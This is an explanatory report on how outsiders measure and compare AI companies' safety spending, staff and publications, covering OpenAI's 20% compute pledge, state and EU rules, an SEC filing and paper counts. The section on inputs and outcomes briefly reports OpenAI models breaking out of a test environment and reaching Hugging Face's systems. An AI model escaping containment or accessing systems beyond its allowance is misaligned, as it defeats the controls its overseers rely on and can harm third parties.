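# Standardised reporting of AI companies' safety work, and whether it changes what they do

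## Why outsiders want figures on AI safety work

Companies that train AI models also put money, staff time and compute (the computing power used to train, test, study or run AI models) into making them safer. This work produces research papers, tools and sometimes support for researchers elsewhere. Together, these resources and results make up a company's safety contribution. Outsiders who want to know how large it is depend on disclosure, which is information a company gives to people outside it, by choice or because a law requires it. To compare companies, they also need a reporting standard, which is a shared set of definitions and rules that produces the same figure for the same activity, whoever reports it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a promise in 2023 that shows what happens without such a standard.

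### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at this research as a human and then run it at enormous scale, so the team needed compute above almost everything else. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

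The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its remaining 25 or so members to other work. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had folded them into its broader research arm.

Shortly afterwards, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about six people familiar with the team had all told Fortune it never got close to 20%. By their account, the team had an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. The sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began, but Leike had already written publicly that the team was at times "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

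So OpenAI was probably not keeping the pledge as most readers understood it, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had broken it. The 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the post gave neither the size of that total nor a schedule for providing the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said that the team itself never learned whether to expect 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it at the end. On that last reading, OpenAI could provide 2% a year for three years, leave 14% for the fourth, and not be in breach until the four years end in July 2027. OpenAI also did not commit to publishing any account of the compute it had used.

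The pledge was also a share of a fixed base, so it shrinks relative to OpenAI's total compute as that total grows. If a company's compute doubled every year, for example, it would have eight times as much after three years, and 20% of the original stock would be 2.5% of what it then owned or rented. In that case, anyone who remembered the pledge as "a fifth of OpenAI's compute" would overestimate it by a factor of eight.

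In July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other U.S. senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI's original pledge was narrower, covering only computing resources "secured to date" and research on superintelligence. OpenAI answered that it would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Because the senators had asked for the percentage only if the company would not honour the commitment, OpenAI could answer without giving one.

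Altman then posted, in a message that NDTV reproduced, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The 2023 post gives this some support, because OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But it expected them to contribute to controlling superintelligent AI, and it distinguished the new team's work from its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. The promise is much easier to keep if safety work of any kind counts.

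Outsiders are not much better placed now. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI flatly denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, but the accounts differ on whether this means OpenAI still has a Preparedness team. A count of the people doing this work before and after the change would have been more informative than either statement.

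### A third of the research budget

OpenAI chose its own target, whereas *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Science published in May 2024, proposes one for the whole field. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. It argues that some problems need dedicated work because they will not go away as models improve. These include catching a model that gives false but convincing answers and establishing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The paper cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety.

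The one-third figure reflects how seriously the authors take the stakes, not an estimate of what the research would cost. It is also imprecise. They call it comparable to spending on capabilities, which is true only if roughly another third of the budget goes to neither safety nor capabilities. Their list of safety problems includes reducing bias, making systems behave reliably in unfamiliar situations and defending against misuse, so a company could get some way towards a third by counting work it already does to keep customers from complaining.

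Later proposals have gone back to compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would set a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research and another for customers. Gan's own economic model starts from an imaginary company that is assumed to put 50% of its compute into capability research (making models more powerful), 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The example shows how much a safety percentage depends on whether it is a share of all compute or only of research compute. This company devotes 5% of all its compute to safety, which is 9% of its research compute. If it left its customers' share alone and raised safety to a third of research compute, safety would take about 18% of the total, so a demand for a third of research compute can be nearly the same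 as a demand for a fifth of all compute.

The source of extra safety compute also matters, though the reported safety share would be the same whatever the source. If Gan's company takes the compute from capability research, more powerful models arrive later, but if it takes the compute from customers, their arrival dates don't change.

In August 2026 OpenAI produced a new 20%. It had begun monitoring its riskiest work more closely, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the system added about a fifth to the compute cost of whatever it covered. Someone lining up the published figures would have this:

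| Where the figure appears | Share | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date | Controlling superintelligent AI | Four years, no schedule |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least one-third | AI research and development budget | Safety and ethical use | Not stated |
| U.S. Senate letter, July 2024 | 20% | The company's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
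| Altman's post in NDTV, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |
| OpenAI's monitoring, in Constantin, August 2026 | About 20% added | Compute cost of the monitored work | Monitoring | While the monitoring runs |

Each row of the table measures something different. A spending target needs a reporting standard because the second column is only useful if the last three are filled in the same way for every company. The column on what counts as safety is the hardest to fill in consistently because, as Gan notes, genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

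Even with good definitions, a company still writes its own report. Assurance means that an outside party checks the evidence and states its conclusion on whether the report is accurate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls its general approach "trust but verify": companies publish information under clear standards, and independent parties test the claims. If OpenAI had reported in 2024 that it was at 20%, a standard would have let readers understand the number, and assurance would have given them a reason to believe it.

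### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Every figure in the table is an input measure, which records what a company spends. Output measures record what the spending produces, such as the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. Outcome measures record how much safer the systems become. One example would be the number of times a year that a company's models break out of a test environment. OpenAI's models did so in July 2026 and, by Constantin's account, got into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face.

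Most people care most about outcomes, but these are hard to measure well. Escapes are rare, and the count also falls if a company runs fewer tests or looks less carefully. Inputs are easier to count but are weaker evidence of safety. If OpenAI learned to do the same monitoring with half the compute, its reported input would drop without putting anyone in greater danger. Input figures are better evidence of a company's priorities than of its results. They are still worth having, because the complaint about the Superalignment team was about priorities.

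A report on safety contributions also differs from a model-risk report, which covers what one system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Most existing AI reporting rules concern model risks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on the same kind of risk, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. A contribution report covers a company over a period, as a set of accounts does. A company may spend heavily on safety and still release a dangerous model, or spend very little and do no harm because its models are weak.

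### From a report to a change in conduct

Publishing a number does not by itself make anyone safer. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), the transparency policy researchers Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil described how it might help. Someone makes a different decision because of a company's report, that decision hurts or benefits the company, and the company notices and adjusts. Hygiene grades in restaurant windows are the easy case. Diners avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, so the owner loses trade and cleans the kitchen. This works because diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, understand it at a glance, and can eat somewhere else nearby. Even then, the owner might find it cheaper to win over the inspector than to clean the kitchen, and an AI company might find it cheaper to relabel existing work as safety than to do more safety work.

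Investors ought to be powerful users of these figures, since a company needs their money. But an investor who reads that a fifth of a company's compute goes to safety could see it as insurance against a ruinous accident or as compute that a competitor is spending on a better product. If the worst harms would fall on the public and not on shareholders, investors have a financial reason to prefer the competitor. Constantin relayed a disputed account in which OpenAI described the change to its Preparedness team as streamlining before it offered shares to the public. If that account is right, the prospect of outside investors did not protect a separate safety team and may have helped to end it.

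Customers can switch to another supplier, but a contribution report would seldom give them a reason to. A firm buying an AI model wants to know that it will not leak data or invent facts, and the firm can learn little about either from the share of compute devoted to superintelligence. Extra safety work may even make customers' service worse, since cutting that service is one of the two ways to free up resources for it in Gan's model. OpenAI promised not to bill customers for its new monitoring, which is generous but also leaves customers without a charge on their invoices to ask about.

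The 2023 pledge probably influenced staff more than anyone else. The post announcing it also advertised jobs, and the offer of so much compute gave researchers who cared about the problem good reason to join. Staff, unlike outsiders, could also see whether the compute arrived. When it fell short, Leike resigned and criticised the company in public. This did OpenAI some harm, and the company adjusted, though the change outsiders could see was to its exit paperwork. According to Bloomberg, it told the senators that, apart from mutual agreements, it would not enforce terms that stop former employees from criticising it. Outsiders still cannot tell whether safety researchers then got more compute. Resigning can also weaken the side that the person supported. Kahn's sources thought that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win compute for it, so his departure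 made compute harder to get.

Regulators and legislators can demand a figure, and if a law backs the demand, they can punish a company for giving a false one. The five senators had no such law behind their request, only a letter with a deadline. Even an honest percentage would have been of limited use to them, because no rule set a minimum. A company that admitted to 3% might have been embarrassed, but it would not have broken any rule.

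Rival companies have the expertise to understand the figures and a strong incentive to read them. A high figure might shame them into matching it, but they might equally infer that a competitor has less compute left for capability research and that this is a good moment to press ahead. When OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its research systems, Anthropic did not follow its example. Constantin reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, which may have been true of its own systems.

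Public rankings are one way to use rivalry between companies to encourage safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI, graded nine companies in July 2026, based partly on a survey that five of them completed. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. Those four companies took the top four places, and a company does not lose rank to rivals that weaken their commitments at the same time.

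## Finding what AI companies report now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks nine AI companies, based partly on a survey that included a question about how many people each company had working on technical safety research. Outsiders rarely ask AI companies such direct questions, but there are several other places to look for an answer.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary questionnaire for the G7 governments. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index from what companies make public. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with its AI Act. Companies that offer shares to the American public must describe their business in filings with the Securities and Exchange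 Commission (SEC).

The table shows what each format collects about safety contributions, as opposed to model risks.

| Format | Safety spending | Compute for safety | Safety staff | Research output | Support for outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 questionnaire | Description, no amount | Not asked | Not asked | Description | Description |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Cost of the model only | Division among teams | Structure of teams | Not asked | Credits and access |
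| Future of Life Institute survey and index, July 2026 | Not asked | Not asked | Number of technical staff | Institute checks public sources | Institute checks public sources |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not in their common template | Not in their common template | Not in their common template | Not in their common template | Not in their common template |
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" resources, no set amount | "Appropriate" resources, no set amount | "Appropriate" resources, no set amount | Not asked | Free access for some evaluators |
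| SEC filings | Total research and development; no safety split required | Total costs, if they matter to investors | Total employees | Not asked | Not asked |

### Questionnaires and indexes

The G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can take part by answering questions in seven areas and updating its answers each year. The OECD publishes the answers online but does not audit them, and the framework has no penalty for false answers.

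One of the seven areas is research and investment. The OECD asks how an organisation advances both in security, safety, bias, disinformation, fairness, explainability and several other subjects, and whether it joins outside projects on AI safety. A company can answer fully by listing its programmes, without saying how much it spends. If it volunteered a sum, that sum would cover a far wider field than the Superalignment team's research, and readers couldn't tell how much went to work of that kind.

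Researchers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index check whether a company has disclosed each of 100 items about its flagship model, and companies can send them information that was not public before. The third edition, from December 2025, came close to the contents of a contribution report, with indicators for how a company divides compute among the teams that build and release the model, how it organises those teams, and whether it offers free credits to outside researchers.

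But the index gives companies points for disclosing information, regardless of what they disclose. A company that used 1% of its compute for safety would get the same point as one that used 30%, if both published the figure. The only penalty for leaving an indicator blank is losing the point. This scoring makes sense for a transparency index, but readers who want the percentage have to look in the company's disclosure. The index also covers only one model per company, so it could miss research on how to control future systems.

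The Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to nine companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not. xAI missed the survey for the first time since the first edition of the institute's index. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing policies, and only one asked for a staff count. The institute runs the survey about twice a year and publishes the answers in full. It acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

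### The question about safety staff

The question was for companies with at least one team working mainly on technical AI safety research. The institute's examples of such research were supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, testing for dangerous capabilities, studying how models work inside, controlling models that might not be trustworthy, testing whether models behave as intended, and modelling risks.

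The institute asked companies for each team's name, with a link if it had a website, its mission, and its approximate number of full-time equivalent (FTE) technical staff, meaning researchers and research engineers. An FTE count treats two half-time people as one. In describing a team's mission, companies were to distinguish immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards, from longer-term research. The institute also told companies to count each person only once, under their main team, which stops a company from counting the same researcher under alignment, evaluations and interpretability.

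The Future of Life Institute had asked the same question in its July 2025 edition, and the Future of Life Institute asked it again for December 2025, so it is possible to follow the answers over a year:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Multiple teams", no number | Seven teams and projects, no number | Eight teams and projects, no number |
| Anthropic | Not among the published replies | Four teams "and more", no number | Four teams "and more", no number |
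| Google DeepMind | Not among the published replies | No answer shown | No answer shown |
| Meta | Not among the published replies | Not among the published replies | Teams named, no number |
| xAI | Four FTEs | No answer shown | Did not return the survey |
| Z.ai | Confidential | 20–30 | 10+ |

Z.ai was the only company to give a number in 2026. Its answer, "10+", is hard to use because it has no upper limit and covers a single Safety Center. Z.ai described the center's mission as immediate product safety, so the answer is no evidence that anyone at Z.ai does the longer-term research the question also covered.

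The apparent fall from 20–30 is also hard to interpret. The earlier figure covered an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable product, and much of that work has little to do with safety. Z.ai may have halved its safety staff, or it may have kept the same staff and counted one team instead of three, in which case both answers could be true.

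xAI gave the most exact reply in any edition. In July 2025 it reported three people on a mixture of fundamental research and model improvements, and one on product safety. It then left the question unanswered in December and the whole survey unanswered in 2026. There is no evidence that the small number was the reason, but a company that admits to four people has given its critics something to quote, and a company that lists eight team names has not. The institute's 2026 recommendations told xAI to build a substantial safety team. They included nothing of the kind for Google DeepMind, which has not given a number in any of the three editions.

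Google DeepMind's cell may be empty because of a layout mistake rather than a refusal to answer. The institute seems to have made at least one such mistake in the row above, where an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's list went from seven entries to eight because it added the Preparedness team. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed in August about whether this team still existed. OpenAI had set it up in 2023, so its addition to the list in 2026 is not evidence of new hiring. The number of teams listed also doesn't show whether staffing has fallen, because a team can shrink and stay on the list.

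When the institute asked whether companies had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) safe and controllable, OpenAI volunteered that its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience". The foundation planned to invest at least the first $1 billion in the year from March 2026. OpenAI did not say how much would go to resilience, which includes industry standards and independent testing as well as safety research. Because the commitment is the foundation's, a report on the company's own contribution would have to show it separately or leave it out.

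The survey treated support for outside researchers mainly as a possible conflict of interest. When the institute asked whether outside testers were independent, OpenAI said it gives them free credits to use its models, and Google DeepMind said it pays them for their time. Both arrangements could count as safety contributions, but the institute did not ask how much they were worth.

### What the laws require

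Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, a term that generally means companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53 limits the term to those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

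These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They review the framework every year and publish a report with each new frontier model. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services unpublished summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

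New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same plan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the three laws share a core template and that Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two. The Daily Herald reported that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in late 2025. The state amended it in 2026, and Illinois enacted its law in July 2026.

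| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

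The Illinois law's main innovation is its audit requirement, under which developers will have to hire an independent third party each year to check that they are complying with the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as going well beyond California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties and the later start for the audit, and adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Much as in California, the public and the state receive different information. The framework is made public, while the emergency management agency receives summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

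The template has no place for a company's safety budget or staff numbers, but SB 53 gives legal force to any figure a large developer chooses to put in its framework. The developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. If OpenAI had put its 20% compute pledge in such a framework, California's attorney general could have sued it for failing to provide the compute, and separately for falsely claiming to have provided it.

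OpenAI could still have dropped the pledge by rewriting the framework, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it would at least have had to retract the promise publicly. The same rule gives a company's lawyers a good reason to keep percentages out of the framework from the start.

The fines are unlikely to worry the largest developers much. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), or about $1 million every eleven minutes. A public finding that the company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than a fine.

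### Whether the state laws will last

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the House draft in June 2026. The draft would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

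The Senate version goes further in both regulating AI companies and overriding state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The state laws stand unless Congress passes one of these drafts or something similar.

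The wording of the override may prevent states from requiring contribution reports. A rule that made companies report how much compute they put into safety could well count as "targeting the development of AI models". If Congress passed the House draft early in 2027, the three-year override would still be in force in January 2028, when Illinois's audits are due to begin.

### Resources under the EU code

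The EU deals more directly with contributions, though it does not make them public. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Companies can choose to show compliance by signing the code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. The code's safety chapter is for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

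A company that signs this chapter agrees to give the people responsible for managing serious risks appropriate staff, money and compute, and its senior management must oversee the allocation. This covers three of the five columns in the table of formats. The code sets no minimum, and "appropriate" means appropriate to the risks of that company's models, so two companies could comply with very different budgets. Because the commitment is about managing the risks of particular models, a company could meet it without funding any research of general use to the field. Companies that sign also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release.

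The main reader is the European Commission's AI Office, which receives each company's safety framework and a report on each model, with later updates. The public gets summaries at most. The Commission can demand any further information it needs to check compliance with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving a false or misleading answer.

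The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI what its safety teams receive, as the five senators did in 2024. OpenAI would take a serious legal risk by giving a misleading answer, but outsiders might never learn what it said.

### Anthropic's filing with the SEC

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. An S-1 describes a company's business, finances and risks for potential investors. Once its shares are on sale, the company files yearly and quarterly reports, and anyone can read all these filings on the SEC's website. The SEC does not vouch for their accuracy, as stated on the cover of the S-1, but it can take action over false statements, and investors can sue.

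American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose, so a separate line for safety would be Anthropic's choice. It would most likely appear in management's discussion of research costs or in the notes to the accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, lists ten takeaways from the filing, and none is a figure for safety spending. The filing is over 400 pages long, however, so it may still include one.

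Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's judgement of tone, but a company selling shares does have reason to make its safety effort sound affordable, whereas OpenAI had reason to make its effort sound large when it was recruiting researchers in 2023. A company's prospectus could therefore suggest lower safety spending than its recruitment page, even if every sentence in both were true.

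The filing does give a total for compute spending, which OpenAI's pledge lacked. Tully reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If Anthropic disclosed that safety work took 5% of this, readers could work out that it came to $280 million for the quarter, and check the next quarter's claim against a new total. Anthropic also updated its numbers promptly. Within about a week of the first filing, it had added third-quarter results and put its future compute commitments at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A company that can state its commitments to the nearest $100 million has good records of what it pays for compute, but it would still have to work out how much of that goes to safety.

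The same amendment contained new text on AI safety, and the next one contained more. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what the company told investors about it. At first Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. With *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, Anthropic had revised the filing three times in just over three weeks, too often for a twice-yearly survey to keep up.

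A day before the November announcement, Anthropic published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the safety document covered one model and the filing was based on how Anthropic expected its research as a whole to progress. Someone who read only the safety document would have missed the more important news. Contribution figures have the same problem, because a company could truthfully report that it spent little on making one model safe in a year when it spent heavily on safety research for later ones.

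Anthropic must also report to its shareholders on how it is promoting its public purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires such companies to give shareholders a statement on their purpose at least every two years, including facts that show how well they have done against standards their own boards have chosen. Anthropic's directors could choose the number of safety researchers or safety work's share of compute as a standard, and would then have to report it, but they could also choose standards that involve neither.

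## Estimating a company's safety work from public records

Most companies gave no number when the Future of Life Institute asked about their safety staff, but outsiders can still count the safety research a company publishes and look for the help it gives to outside researchers. Several people have made such counts. For Anthropic, one suggests that safety work is growing and another that safety is losing ground.

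### Counting publications

Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch tracked companies' safety practices, started a *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* and later continued it to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended it to 31 May 2026 and added five companies he had not covered.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
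| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A publication counts if it could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). This includes research on how models work internally, how to supervise AI systems, how to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and how to test for dangerous abilities. Tools, code and data also count, though companies nearly always release them with a paper. The list excludes capability research, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and the model cards that accompany new models.

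The 2026 column covers only five months. At that pace, Google DeepMind would reach about 17 publications by the end of the year, nearly double its 2025 figure. But the institute replaced Stein-Perlman as compiler in mid-2025, so some of the increase could come from the institute accepting papers that he would have rejected.

Stein-Perlman called the list's choice of papers "somewhat inconsistent". He mostly ignored papers that company staff wrote with outsiders, which penalises companies that collaborate. He wanted safety researchers to score each paper for quality but dropped the idea because he expected to struggle to find scorers, so a minor paper counts as much as a major one. He also thought a small company deserved more credit than a large one for the same output, but found company size too hard to measure.

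The list drew on earlier work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. Of the 80 papers they found, 39% were on better ways of training models on human feedback and 24% were on models' inner workings. None were on controlling untrustworthy models or on the risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

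This breakdown is probably more useful than the total. It shows funders which subjects the companies neglect, and sceptics that the largest category also helps to sell products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful.

Faulty code left relevant papers out of an earlier version of the study. IAPS's web page for the study gives the total as 61, apparently from before the correction. That is 19 papers, or almost a quarter, below the corrected total of 80. Delaney and colleagues published their code and their list of papers, so readers can check the new total.

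A wider definition produces much larger numbers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Citations partly measure influence, but a famous company's papers may attract them for reasons other than quality.

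### Estimating safety's share of publications

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke used one of Google's Gemini language models to estimate the probability that each title was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title rated 55% likely to be about safety counted the same as one rated 95%. Finally, Finke fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the chance that a publication was about safety had changed over time.

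The curve rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for Google DeepMind and fell for Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's fall "very robust" and concluded that the company's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. But Finke also suggested that the share of safety research might not have changed, and that the curve might have fallen because people working on products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become more vocal.

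These samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, so reclassifying one post would move a typical year's share by six percentage points. OpenAI's posts average about six a year, so one post would move its share by 17 points. The model also had only the titles, which can be a poor guide to a paper's contents.

### Why the two results disagree

Anthropic's safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 in the Future of Life Institute's table, while the share of its posts about safety fell in Finke's analysis. Both can be true, since a company that published 7 safety papers out of 10 in one year and 20 out of 50 two years later would almost triple its count while the share fell from 70% to 40%.

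Finke's sample also left out many safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment website, which Finke's program had not searched. A reader pointed this out in a reply to the version of Finke's article on the forum LessWrong and listed 15 examples. At least one announced a fellowship programme rather than research, but 15 posts is nearly a normal year's worth in Finke's sample. If most of them are recent, including them would reduce or eliminate Anthropic's decline. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version.

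Finke's sample for Google DeepMind, by contrast, included too much. A publications index lists papers of every kind, unlike a company blog, which carries only a few selected items, and Google DeepMind does a lot of research in other sciences. The Future of Life Institute counted 33 safety publications from the company between 2023 and 2025, equal to about 14% of Finke's 233 papers. If half of the 233 had nothing to do with general-purpose AI models, the share among the rest would be 28%. Neither percentage is a proper estimate, because the two lists use different rules, but excluding that half would double the share.

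### The research that companies do not publish

Another reader thought that fixing the sample would not be enough, because the relevant measure is safety's share of all research on frontier models, and companies publish little of the work that makes those models more capable. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months. The reader replied that they rarely publish capabilities research at all, though many still publish safety work, including work with commercial value.

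Suppose a company runs 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects a year, and publishes eight of each. Safety appears to be half of its research. The next year it does the same work but publishes only two capability papers, so safety's apparent share rises to 80%. An outsider would think the company cares more about safety, when it has only become more secretive. Finke's result for Anthropic could be the same error in reverse, if the company talked more about its products while doing as much safety work as before.

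There is good evidence that much research stays out of journals and preprints. *AI's top startups are barely publishing their research* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the journal Science, describes a preprint by John Ioannidis and colleagues on 317 AI companies that had each reached a value of over $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more qualifying papers. Ioannidis's team did not count blog posts or technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work, so the companies disclose more than these figures suggest.

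Some safety research goes unpublished. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on safeguards could help people defeat them, a useful method could help a competitor, and sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. A count of safety publications is therefore a minimum for the work done, and the amount unpublished probably differs between companies.

### Using a partial figure from the company

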